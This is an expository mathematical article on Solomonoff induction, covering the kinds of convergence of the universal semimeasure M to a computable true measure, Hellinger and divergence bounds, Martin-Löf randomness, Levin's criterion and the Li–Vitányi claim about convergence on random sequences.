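# Does Solomonoff prediction converge to the true environment? The Li–Vitányi theorem and its corollary about maximising predictions

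## The predictor, the environment and what convergence could mean

Solomonoff induction is a general method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence without knowing what process produces it. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and algorithmic information theory grew out of his proposal. The method combines the forecasts of roughly all the predictors that a computer can approximate, giving more weight to those with short programs. The combined predictor is called M. Its best-known property is a convergence theorem. If the data come from a probability distribution that a computer can calculate, then with probability one the forecasts of M approach the forecasts of that distribution.

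Ming Li and Paul Vitányi made a stronger claim in their textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, that convergence holds on the individual sequences that are random for the true distribution. They concluded that choosing the continuation with the highest probability under M amounts to choosing the one with the highest probability under the true distribution. Whether they were right depends a good deal on which of several meanings "converge" has.

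### Forecasting a coin

A probability measure μ on infinite bit sequences assigns to every finite string x a number μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because a sequence that begins with x must continue with 0 or 1. The forecast probability that the next bit after x is b is μ(b|x) = μ(xb)/μ(x). Replacing b with a longer string y gives the probability that y follows x.

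Suppose the bits are independent tosses of a coin that lands heads (written 1) with probability θ. A string x with s heads and f tails has probability μ(x) = θ^s·(1−θ)^f, and the next toss is heads with probability μ(1|x) = θ, whatever x is. Someone who does not know θ might average over all values between 0 and 1 with equal weight. This gives Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns heads a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) after s heads in n tosses. After 1101, for example, the forecast is 4/6. By the law of large numbers, the forecast tends to θ with probability one.

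Laplace's rule works for coin flips but for little else. On the alternating sequence 010101…, it keeps giving the next bit a probability of about ½, even though the pattern is obvious after ten bits. Solomonoff wanted a predictor that would learn patterns like this one.

### Building M

The obvious fix is to average over more than coins. We can list candidate measures μ₁, μ₂, and so on, give each a positive weight so that the weights sum to at most 1, and predict with the weighted sum. A natural list would contain every computable measure, meaning every μ for which some program calculates μ(x) to any desired accuracy. But no program can produce that list, because no program can tell which programs compute a measure and which get stuck on some input. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the solution Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, which admits more candidates by relaxing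 two requirements.

One relaxation is that a function ν need only be approximable from below, which means that some program, given x, prints an endless non-decreasing sequence of fractions with limit ν(x). Each fraction is a lower bound on ν(x), but the user can't tell how far below ν(x) it is. The other is that the probabilities need not add up exactly. A semimeasure must only satisfy ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) and have a value of at most 1 for the empty string, so some probability may be lost at each step. A program can list all semimeasures that are approximable from below, and M is a mixture of them.

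There is a more concrete way to get the same object. A monotone machine is a computer that reads its input bit by bit and writes its output bit by bit, never erasing anything. A universal monotone machine can imitate every other one: its input consists of a code for the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input. Feed the universal machine fair coin flips (these have nothing to do with the coin whose tosses one wants to predict). Then M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

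M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p that print x.

"Minimal" means that p would no longer print all of x without its last bit. A 20-bit program adds about one millionth to M(x). One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution once it prints x.

The coin-flip construction is also a mixture. The first few flips spell the code of some machine, with probability 2^(−length of the code), and the remaining flips are random input to that machine, whose output distribution is a semimeasure. So M(x) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(x), with weights that depend on code length. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the coin-flip and mixture constructions define exactly the same class of functions, except for the value at the empty string. Earlier work had shown only that the two agree up to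 constant factors. A common choice of weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, or approximates it from below if ν is not computable.

From the mixture comes the one property on which nearly everything later rests. All the terms are non-negative, so dropping every term except the one for μ can only lower the sum:

M(x) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x.

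This property is called dominance, and the dominance constant w is of order 2^(−K(μ)). If a forecaster's loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then M's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than log(1/w), which is K(μ) bits plus a constant. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length and however its bits were generated. For a coin with θ = 0.7, the program is short, so the bound is small.

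One can also take dominance as the definition. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) defines a universal semimeasure as any semimeasure approximable from below that is at least a positive constant times every other such semimeasure. Many Ms satisfy this definition. Each dominates the others, so any two agree up to a constant factor. Their forecasts can still differ, because a forecast M(xb)/M(x) is a ratio, and the factor between two Ms can be 1 at x and 3 at xb. Sterkenburg notes that two universal semimeasures can fail to settle on the same forecasts along some sequences. Wood and colleagues also showed, with a simple example, that the definition by dominance is strictly wider than the definition by mixture. A claim about "M" may therefore be true of all universal semimeasures or only of some.

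### Missing probability and incomputability

M is a semimeasure and not a measure because some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Wood and colleagues show that when M is a mixture and x has length n, at least a fraction c·2^(−K(n)) of M(x) is lost in this way, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n and c is a positive constant. To prove this, they take any program whose output begins with x and put in front of it an instruction to stop after n bits, which adds about K(n) bits to the program.

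Some writers divide by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of by M(x), so that the forecasts for the next bit sum to 1. Here M(y|x) means the plain ratio M(xy)/M(x). The difference between the two usually fades as the sequence grows, but not on every sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov cite a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, for one version of M, in which a sequence repeats every bit once and the plain forecasts sum to less than 1 by more than a fixed positive amount infinitely often. Rescaling cannot change which next bit has the higher forecast, since it divides both forecasts by the same number. It can change the ranking of longer continuations, because the shortfall from 1 differs from one continuation to another.

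No program can compute M. This follows from the fact that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence, where converging means that the probability it gives the actual next bit tends to 1. For any computable predictor, an algorithm can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and appending a bit to which it gives probability at most ½. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above ½. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. M does converge on every computable sequence, so its forecasts are not computable, and neither is M. The forecasts are also harder to approximate than M itself. Each is a ratio of two numbers that can be approximated from below, so successive estimates of the ratio can rise and fall, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof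 that no program approximates all the forecasts from below.

### Kinds of convergence

Suppose the tosses come from μ. The forecasts of M converge to those of μ in difference if M(b|x) − μ(b|x) tends to 0 as x grows, and in ratio if M(b|x)/μ(b|x) tends to 1. Convergence in ratio implies convergence in difference, since μ(b|x) is at most 1. For a coin with a fixed θ strictly between 0 and 1, the two are equivalent.

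When a true probability shrinks towards zero, the difference between M's prediction and the true probability can vanish while their ratio diverges. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik 2006) considers in effect a coin that wears down, so that the chance of heads on toss n is ½·n^(−3). The probability that heads never comes up is about 0.45, so the all-tails sequence is an ordinary outcome. Along it, M gives heads a probability of order 2^(−K(n)), which is at least of order n^(−2). Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, but the ratio of M's probability to the true one grows at least in proportion to n. This divergence is not peculiar to M. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter 2005) gets the same result from a mixture of just two coins, one wearing down like n^(−3) and the other like n^(−2).

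A continuation is on-sequence if it is the one that occurs and off-sequence otherwise. In the worn-coin example, tails is on-sequence, and its ratio tends to 1. Convergence in difference can hold for both kinds of continuation, but convergence in ratio can reasonably be hoped for only on-sequence. This matters when one uses M to compare continuations, because all but one of them will be off-sequence.

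Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions. Suppose a fair coin lands heads every time. Then M(1|x) tends to 1 while μ(1|x) stays at ½, so M does not converge to μ, and any sensible predictor ought to fail in the same way. The all-heads sequence has probability zero, but so does every other single sequence of fair tosses. A theorem that holds with probability one guarantees that the exceptions have total probability zero, but does not identify them. We would like to know that they are all atypical, like the run of heads. Martin-Löf randomness makes this precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test for μ. The stronger claim is that M converges to μ on every Martin-Löf random sequence. This implies convergence with probability one, because these sequences together have μ-probability 1. The converse does not follow, because a set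 of probability zero can still contain random sequences.

None of this gives a speed of convergence. Hutter also defines convergence in mean sum, which requires the sum of the expected squared errors over all steps to be a finite number C. The expected number of steps with an error above ε is then at most C/ε², but this bound doesn't limit how late those steps can occur.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, distinguish weak merging, which compares forecasts of the next symbol, from strong merging, which compares the probabilities of all events in the infinite future. Laplace's rule, which averages uniformly over a coin's bias θ, can merge weakly without merging strongly. If θ = 0.7, its forecasts for the next toss tend to 0.7. But after any amount of data, it still gives probability zero to the event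 that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7, which has probability one under the true measure. M also merges strongly if μ is computable, because M gives positive weight to μ itself. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state this convergence for all future events, with probability one.

Finally, we may care more about the choice a predictor leads to than about its exact probabilities. A continuation of fixed length is a maximiser for a predictor if no other continuation of that length has a higher conditional probability. With θ = 0.7, heads is the maximiser for μ, and it is also the maximiser for M once M's probabilities for heads and tails are less than 0.2 away from 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. With a fair coin, both sides are maximisers for μ, so any maximiser for M is also one for μ. But if the coin's bias drifts towards ½, the gap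 between the probabilities of heads and tails shrinks as M's error does, and convergence alone does not settle whether M and μ rank the two sides the same way.

Even when a predictor correctly identifies the most probable outcome, acting on that outcome may be a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where missing a cancer incurs a loss of 1 and needless treatment a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without, so it is better to treat the patient even though they probably don't have cancer.

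### What a "true environment" commits one to

Throughout, the sequence is assumed to be drawn from a computable measure μ, the true environment. The sequence itself need not be computable. The measure for a fair coin is computable, but with probability one no program can print the infinite sequence of its tosses. The assumption also requires no mechanism behind the data. Rathmanner and Hutter treat an environment simply as a probability distribution over observations.

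The word "true" can also mislead when a deterministic source looks random. A deterministic program might print bits forever and pass for a fair coin in everyday use. An engineer would describe its output with θ = ½, but M will eventually assign a probability close to 1 to each bit the program prints next. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the true measure here puts all its probability on this single sequence.

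The assumption excludes any measure that no program can calculate. A coin with θ = 0.7 or θ = 1/π satisfies it. If someone picks θ at random from the whole interval, θ is incomputable with probability one, since there are only countably many programs, and μ then falls outside the assumption. But Laplace's mixture over all θ is computable, so M dominates it, and Rathmanner and Hutter derive from this that M predicts almost as well as Laplace's rule even when θ is incomputable. The expected excess loss over the first n tosses may then grow like log n instead of staying bounded, but the average excess per toss still goes to zero.

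Whether the real world is computable is disputed. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg regards this as a substantive assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate. He instead compares M with other predictors, which requires no assumption about nature. By dominance, M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, on every sequence. Related research on the merging of opinions examines when two successful forecasters come to agree. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) traces that idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1937.

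Since μ is a measure, the assumption also rules out sequences that end. The semimeasures in M can lose probability, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two interpretations of this loss. It may be a real chance that the sequence ends, or it may be a defect of the predictors. Under the second interpretation, the mixture is a practical way to combine forecasts, and using it doesn't require believing that any of its members is true. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests padding finite histories with zeros so that they satisfy the assumption.

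## Solomonoff's theorem: convergence with probability one

Suppose that μ is a computable measure, M is a universal semimeasure and the bits come from μ. Let Sₜ be the expected squared error of M's forecast at step t, which is the average of (M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² over all strings x of length t − 1, weighted by μ(x). Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ ½·ln(1/w),

where w is the dominance constant. Since w is of order 2^(−K(μ)), the right side comes to about 0.35 for each bit of K(μ). The sum on the left runs over infinitely many steps, so the errors have to die out.

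Solomonoff originally proved the theorem for a version of M rescaled at every step so that its forecasts sum to 1. According to his *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Péter Gács later proved it for the plain semimeasure, which has a smaller dominance constant and therefore a larger bound, and Hutter extended it from bits to any finite alphabet. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate the result with a sequence of decimal digits that has the successive digits of π at even positions and random digits at odd ones. M's forecasts tend to 1/10 for every digit at the odd positions and to 1 for the correct digit of π at the even positions, even though the pattern is not built into M.

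### When only one sequence is possible

The proof is easiest when μ puts all its probability on a single computable sequence. Then μ(x) = 1 for every prefix x of that sequence, and dominance gives M(x) ≥ w however long x gets. M(x) is its value at the empty string times the product of the probabilities M gave to the bits that occurred. Since this product never falls below w, it can have only a limited number of small factors. If K(μ) = 100 and w = 2^(−100), ignoring the constant factor, M can give the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times.

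Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, expresses this as a bound on the total amount by which the forecasts fall short of 1. Since 1 − a ≤ −ln a, that total is at most ln(1/w). He also notes that M becomes good at long-range prediction here. M(x) decreases along the sequence towards a positive limit, so M(xy)/M(x) tends to 1 for the correct continuation y, even if y keeps getting longer.

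### From dominance to a finite total error

If μ is truly random, μ(x) shrinks along with M(x), but M's logarithmic loss still exceeds μ's by at most ln(1/w) on every string (in natural units instead of bits). Averaging over the strings of length n that μ produces, we get

E[ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₙ))] ≤ ln(1/w),

where E is the average under μ.

Both μ(x₁…xₙ) and M(x₁…xₙ) are products of one-step forecasts (this is the chain rule), so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. If x is the string seen before step t, the average of the t-th term is

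dₜ = Σ μ(b|x)·ln(μ(b|x)/M(b|x)), summed over the possible next bits b.

Statisticians call dₜ the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M's forecast from μ's. So the whole excess loss splits into one-step divergences:

E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum. The proof so far uses only dominance and the chain rule, so it also works for any other predictor that dominates μ, with that predictor's own constant.

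We still have to show that a small divergence means a small error. Write p for μ(0|x) and q for M(0|x). M's forecasts may sum to less than 1, but raising M(1|x) to 1 − q only lowers dₜ, so we can assume that they sum to 1. When q = p, both dₜ and 2(p − q)² are zero. As q moves away from p, dₜ grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)), and 2(p − q)² grows at the rate 4|q − p|. The first rate is at least as large as the second because q(1 − q) never exceeds ¼. Hence 2(p − q)² ≤ dₜ, and summing over the steps gives Solomonoff's bound.

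The same divergences also limit how much probability M loses. Because ln r ≤ r − 1, dₜ is at least 1 − M(0|x) − M(1|x), the probability missing at step t. The expected total missing probability is therefore at most ln(1/w), or about K(μ)·ln 2. Solomonoff lists this bound in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* as a 2008 result. The bound explains why plain and rescaled forecasts usually eventually agree.

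Convergence with probability one follows from Solomonoff's bound. A non-negative random sum with a finite average is finite with probability one, and the terms of a finite sum tend to zero. So M(b|x) − μ(b|x) tends to 0 with probability one, for both values of b. Vitányi and Li remark that the bound is not strong enough to give convergence with probability one. This argument shows that they are mistaken about convergence in difference, though their remark has some merit for convergence in ratio.

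### Rare events and the Hellinger distance

Squared error is a poor measure of mistakes about rare events. Suppose that from step 2 onwards, the true probability of a 1 at step t is 1/t, independently of the past, and a predictor assigns it probability 2/t. The squared errors are 1/t², which have a finite sum. But the probabilities 1/t sum to infinity, so with probability one there are infinitely many 1s, and the predictor assigns each of them twice its true probability.

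The squared Hellinger distance, called simply the Hellinger distance from here on, is more sensitive to this. It compares square roots:

hₜ = Σ (√M(b|x) − √μ(b|x))², summed over the next bits b.

For the predictor just described, hₜ is at least (√2 − 1)²/t, so the distances add up to infinity. M cannot make this mistake, because hₜ ≤ dₜ. To see this, apply −ln u ≥ 1 − u to u = √(M(b|x)/μ(b|x)). This gives dₜ ≥ 2 − 2·Σ√(μ(b|x)·M(b|x)), and multiplying out the squares in hₜ shows that hₜ is no larger than that. Hence

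E[h₁] + E[h₂] + E[h₃] + … ≤ ln(1/w).

With K(μ) = 100 bits, ln(1/w) is about 69.3. Every step with hₜ ≥ 0.01 uses up at least 0.01 of this budget, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 6,930. At all the other steps each of M's forecasts is less than 0.2 away from the true probability, because the square roots differ by less than 0.1 and add up to at most 2. (Solomonoff's bound on squared errors allows at most about 3,470 expected steps on which M's forecast for 0 is off by 0.1 or more.)

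An average of 6,930 could still hide a small chance of an enormous number. From the average alone, the best one can say is that the total Hellinger distance exceeds 89.3 with probability at most 69.3/89.3, or 78%. Hutter and Muchnik proved something much stronger in what they call Lemma 4. For every c > 0,

P[h₁ + h₂ + … ≥ ln(1/w) + c] ≤ e^(−c/2).

With c = 20, the chance that the total reaches 89.3 is at most e^(−10), about one in 22,000. The chance of 8,932 or more steps with hₜ ≥ 0.01 is no larger.

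Their proof, which uses a construction of Vladimir Vovk's from 1987, introduces a third predictor R between M and μ. R's forecast for b is proportional to √(μ(b|x)·M(b|x)). To make its forecasts sum to 1, one has to divide by the sum of these square roots, which is at most 1 − hₜ/2 and therefore at most e^(−hₜ/2). So the further apart M and μ are at a step, the more R gains from the division. Multiplying over n steps and using dominance,

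R(x₁…xₙ) ≥ μ(x₁…xₙ)·√w·e^((h₁+…+hₙ)/2).

The left side adds up to at most 1 over all strings of length n, so the average of e^((h₁+…+hₙ)/2) under μ is at most 1/√w. A non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, which gives the tail bound. Hutter and Muchnik add that one can't increase the ½ in the exponent in general, because for M the average is then infinite for some computable μ.

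No such exponential tail holds for the divergences. A counterexample is the mixture of a fair coin and a source that prints only 1s, with weight ½ each, when the fair coin is the true source. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) also uses this pair of measures as an example. If the coin lands 1 twenty times in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million, the mixture predicts another 1 with probability close to one, and the divergences add up to more than 65. An exponential tail of the same form would give a sum this large a chance of less than one in 10^13. Hellinger distances can't grow like this because hₜ is never more than 2.

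### When the errors occur

All these bounds limit M's total error, but not how late the errors can occur. For example, suppose a sequence is all 0s except for a single 1 at position T. If T has a short description, as 10^100 does, then K(μ) is small. But the program that prints only 0s fits the data until step T, when M gives the 1 a probability of order 2^(−K(T)). The largest T that a program of k bits can print grows faster than any computable function of k, so no computable function of K(μ) bounds the time of M's last large error.

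Solomonoff answers a related objection, that a predictor which makes few errors after seeing many algebra questions will start making errors again if the questions switch to linguistics. He agrees that it will, but points out that a source able to answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions. The bound on total error was therefore larger from the start, and the errors made on algebra had not yet reached it.

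A finite total does not imply that the individual errors decrease faster than 1/n, although Solomonoff concludes that it does, and Vitányi and Li make the same claim about Sₙ. Hutter's counterexample is a series of numbers in which aₜ is 1/√t if t is a cube and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + …, which is finite, but at t = 1,000,000 the term is 0.001, a thousand times 1/t.

M itself behaves like this even on the simplest sequence, all 0s. At step n it still gives a 1 a probability of order 2^(−K(n)), by the estimate that Hutter and Muchnik used for the worn coin. If n = 2^k, a program for n needs only to specify k, which takes at most about 2·log k bits. M's error at that step is therefore at least of order 1/k², and its square at least of order 1/k⁴. Once k is large, even the squared error is far greater than 1/n = 2^(−k).

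The mean of the expected squared errors over the first n steps does decrease like 1/n. It is at most ln(1/w)/(2n), which is about 0.000035 for K(μ) = 100 and a million steps. The errors at individual steps need not decrease monotonically, and they don't on the all-0 sequence. Hutter notes that if they did decrease monotonically, the error at step t would have to be smaller than 1/√t in the long run.

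### Blocks, and the whole future

One often wants to predict more than the next bit. Fix a length m and compare the probabilities that M and μ give to all blocks y of m bits following x. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two block forecasts is the expected sum of the next m one-step divergences. Now add this up over all starting points. Each step belongs to at most m of the blocks, so

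the expected block divergences sum to at most m·ln(1/w).

The Hellinger distance between the block forecasts is again at most their divergence, so M(y|x) − μ(y|x) tends to 0 with probability one for every block y of length m. For m = 10 and K(μ) = 100, the total is at most 693, and the expected number of starting points at which the block forecasts differ by a Hellinger distance of 0.01 or more is at most about 69,300. The factor m comes entirely from the overlaps between blocks. If we cut the sequence into consecutive, non-overlapping blocks and predict each as a whole, the total is again at most ln(1/w).

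The overlapping bound grows with m, so it does not establish strong merging, which also covers events that depend on the whole infinite future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that covers these events, describing two people with different opinions who watch the same data. Let P and Q be probability measures on infinite sequences, and suppose that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability one, the largest difference between their conditional probabilities for any future event tends to zero.

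Dominance is more than enough for this. After rescaling M to a measure, every event has a μ-probability at most 1/w times its M-probability, so any event with M-probability zero also has μ-probability zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to Bayesian mixtures in this way. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies it to two rescaled universal predictors and concludes that they almost surely come to agree. The theorem also covers off-sequence forecasts. As *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) points out, agreement about all future events implies that the one-step forecasts converge in difference for every symbol, whether or not it occurs.

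QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio of the two measures, here μ(x)/M(x) with M rescaled. If the data came from M, this ratio would be a martingale and would converge to a limit. Under μ, the expected disagreement about the future equals half the expected distance, under M, between the current ratio and its limit. Dominance keeps the ratio below 1/w, so this expected distance goes to zero. A further argument then gives convergence with probability one.

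Blackwell and Dubins get the whole future and give up the rate, and the price can be high. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch a coin with a 65% chance of heads. One starts out expecting heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. After 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.011, but there is still an event in the infinite future on which their probabilities differ by 0.23. (The coin's own measure is not absolutely continuous with respect to either opinion, so the two people merge here for a different reason than Blackwell and Dubins's.)

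*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for agreement about the whole future. A weaker condition is enough for agreement about the next symbol, as the earlier example of Laplace's rule shows.

### Convergence in ratio

The second classical result, due to Gács, is that M(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁)/μ(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁) tends to 1 with probability one, where xₜ is the bit that occurs. It holds on-sequence only, as the worn coin has already shown. The proof follows the ratio

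Zₙ = M(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ)

along the sequence. One can picture Zₙ as the capital of a gambler who starts with at most 1 and bets at the odds that μ makes fair, dividing the money between 0 and 1 in M's proportions. After x, the next bit is b with probability μ(b|x), and the capital becomes M(xb)/μ(xb). Its expected value is therefore at most

(M(x0) + M(x1))/μ(x) ≤ M(x)/μ(x).

On average the capital stays the same or falls, and any probability that M loses is money thrown away. A process with this property is a supermartingale. (Vitányi and Li call it a submartingale, but for a semimeasure the inequality runs the other way.)

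Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. Suppose a gambler's money Zₙ kept moving from below 1 to above 2 and back. A second gambler could copy the first one's bets only during the rises, and at least double their money each time. But the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 2^k at fair odds is at most 2^(−k), so the chance that Zₙ does this forever is zero. The same argument works for any other pair of levels. Since there are only countably many pairs of fractions, the chance that Zₙ oscillates forever between any such pair is also zero.

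So Zₙ tends to a limit, and dominance makes the limit positive, because Zₙ ≥ w throughout. The rest is division. If y is the block of m bits that follows x₁…xₙ, then

M(y|x₁…xₙ)/μ(y|x₁…xₙ) = Zₙ₊ₘ/Zₙ,

and both Zₙ₊ₘ and Zₙ tend to the same positive number, so the quotient tends to 1. Here m can even grow with n.

It matters that the limit is positive. If a coin is fair and a predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.6, Zₙ still converges, but to 0, and the one-step ratio jumps between 1.2 and 0.8 forever.

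Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves convergence without martingales. The expected value of (√(M(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁)/μ(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁)) − 1)², given the past, is at most hₜ, because averaging over the next bit multiplies each term by μ(b|x) and gives the terms of the Hellinger distance. The expected Hellinger distances have a finite sum, so the ratio converges to 1 with probability one. Unlike Doob's theorem, this proof also bounds the expected number of steps at which the ratio is far from 1. With K(μ) = 100, the on-sequence ratio lies outside the range from 0.81 to 1.21 at no more than about 6,930 steps on average.

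### One sequence at a time

We can't determine from these theorems whether M's forecasts converge to ½ on one particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. The figure of 6,930 is an average over all the sequences that μ might have produced, and the tail bound also concerns the whole collection. We could add any single sequence of fair tosses to the exceptions and every statement above would remain true.

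In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk says the main disadvantage of measure-theoretic results in this area is that they are "bulk", and he looks for pointwise ones. Algorithmic randomness is one way to get pointwise results. Huttegger and colleagues prove such a result for computable measures. A sequence passes a certain family of effective tests for μ exactly when, along that sequence, the one-step forecasts of every computable measure that starts out close enough to μ merge with those of μ. "Close enough" is a condition on the average ratios between the two measures, stronger than absolute continuity. Their theorem does not apply to M, because M is not computable.

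## The Li–Vitányi theorem and the gap in its proof

To ask whether M converges on every typical sequence, we need a definition of typicality for individual sequences. Per Martin-Löf gave one in 1966, based on statistical hypothesis testing. To test whether a coin is fair, a statistician chooses a set of improbable outcomes in advance, such as all strings with far too many heads, and rejects the hypothesis if the outcome falls in that set. Under Martin-Löf's definition, a typical sequence lies outside every such set that a program can list. The restriction to sets a program can list is necessary because each infinite sequence of fair tosses forms a set of probability zero by itself, so no sequence lies outside all sets of probability zero.

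### Effective tests

Let μ be a computable measure. A Martin-Löf test is a program that lists finite strings, possibly infinitely many, for each level m = 1, 2, 3, and so on. It rejects a sequence at level m if the sequence begins with one of the strings listed for m. The set of sequences it rejects at level m must have μ-probability at most 2^(−m). A sequence fails the test if the test rejects it at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random for μ if it fails no test.

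Vitányi and Li give an example of a test for the fair coin that checks only the odd positions. It rejects a sequence at level m if the first m odd positions all hold a 1, which happens with probability 2^(−m). A sequence with a 1 at every odd position and coin tosses at the even ones fails this test, even though half of its bits are random and, with probability one, no program can print it. Other tests reject sequences that violate the law of large numbers.

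There are only countably many tests, and a sequence drawn from μ fails each of them with probability zero, so the random sequences have μ-probability 1. One can also combine all the tests into one. A program can list every test by going through all programs and cutting off any that is about to reject too much. The combined test rejects at level m whatever the i-th test rejects at level m + i. The probabilities of these rejections add up to at most 2^(−m), so the combination is itself a test, and a sequence that fails any test fails this one too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* points out, a single property therefore picks out all the random sequences.

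### Levin's criterion

In 1973 Leonid Levin gave an equivalent definition that uses M instead of tests. A sequence is random for μ if and only if there is a constant c such that

M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c·μ(x₁…xₙ) for all n.

The ratio Zₙ = M(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) is the capital of the gambler from the proof of Gács's theorem. A sequence is random if this capital stays bounded. The randomness deficiency of the sequence is the base-2 logarithm of the largest value that Zₙ reaches or approaches.

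To see why the two definitions agree, suppose first that Zₙ is unbounded on some sequence. Consider the test that rejects a sequence at level m if Zₙ ever exceeds 2^m. The chance of this is at most 2^(−m), because that bounds the chance of ever multiplying one's money by more than 2^m at fair odds. A program can also list the strings on which Zₙ exceeds 2^m, because M is approximable from below and the program will eventually detect any x with M(x) > 2^m·μ(x). This is therefore a Martin-Löf test, and the sequence on which Zₙ is unbounded fails it.

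Suppose a sequence fails some test. For each m, a second gambler bets 2^(−m) of their starting capital that the test rejects the sequence at level 2m. This event has probability at most 2^(−2m), so a fair bet can pay 2^(2m) times the stake, which is 2^m times the starting capital. Every bet eventually pays off, so the gambler's capital grows without bound. Multiplying the capital by μ(x) gives a semimeasure that is approximable from below, and M is at least a positive constant times any such semimeasure. So Zₙ is unbounded too.

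Any two universal semimeasures agree up to a constant factor, so the criterion does not depend on the choice of M. A different M can change the deficiency by a constant, but not whether it is finite.

### Zeros, π and coin tosses

A fair coin gives every string x of n bits the probability μ(x) = 2^(−n). A short program prints zeros forever, so M(x) stays above a positive constant along the all-zero sequence. Zₙ therefore grows in proportion to 2^n, so the sequence is not random.

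The binary digits of π look irregular, and nobody has found a frequency test that they fail. But a program can print them. If that program is 1,000 bits long, Zₙ is at least about 2^9000 after 10,000 digits. The digits also fail the test that rejects, at level m, every sequence that begins with the first m digits of π. The same reasoning applies to every computable sequence, however irregular it looks.

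Randomness is relative to a measure, and these sequences are non-random for the fair coin. Along a computable sequence, M(x) stays between a positive constant and 1, so Zₙ stays bounded exactly when μ(x₁…xₙ) does not tend to zero. A computable sequence is therefore random for μ if and only if μ gives the whole infinite sequence a positive probability. The all-tails sequence, for example, is random for the worn coin.

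For a sequence of real coin tosses, the chance that Zₙ ever reaches 2^k is at most 2^(−k), so the deficiency is below 10 bits with probability at least 1,023/1,024. No program can print a sequence that is random for the fair coin, but one can still define specific examples. IIT Kanpur's *Martin-Löf randomness* (2023) gives Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a certain kind of universal computer halts when its program is chosen by coin flips. The first n binary digits of Omega are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt, so no program much shorter than n bits can print those digits.

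Randomness is also a property of the whole infinite sequence. Putting a thousand zeros in front of a random sequence raises its deficiency to about 1,000 bits, but this is still finite, so the sequence is still random. Vitányi and Li note that finite strings can't be divided this sharply, since it would be odd to call a string with m zeros random and one with m + 1 zeros non-random.

### Why convergence on every random sequence looks natural

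Levin's criterion puts an upper limit on Zₙ, and dominance already gave a lower one. If the deficiency is d, then Zₙ stays between w and 2^d. With w = 2^(−100) and d = 10, M's total logarithmic loss is never more than 100 bits above μ's or more than 10 bits below it. After a million bits, their average losses per bit differ by at most 0.0001. So M's average loss per bit approaches μ's on every random sequence.

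This comes close to convergence of the forecasts themselves. If M's forecasts kept differing noticeably from μ's, one would expect M to predict worse than μ again and again, and dominance limits M's total loss relative to μ. M could offset these losses by predicting better than μ equally often by chance, but those successes ought to form a pattern, and a random sequence has no patterns that a test can detect.

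Other laws of probability lead one to expect the same. The law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm hold with probability one, and they also hold on every Martin-Löf random sequence, because any sequence that violates them fails an effective test for randomness. Solomonoff's theorem looks like another such law. Hutter and Muchnik eventually refuted the general claim, but they say that such a result would be particularly natural for M because one can define randomness in terms of M itself.

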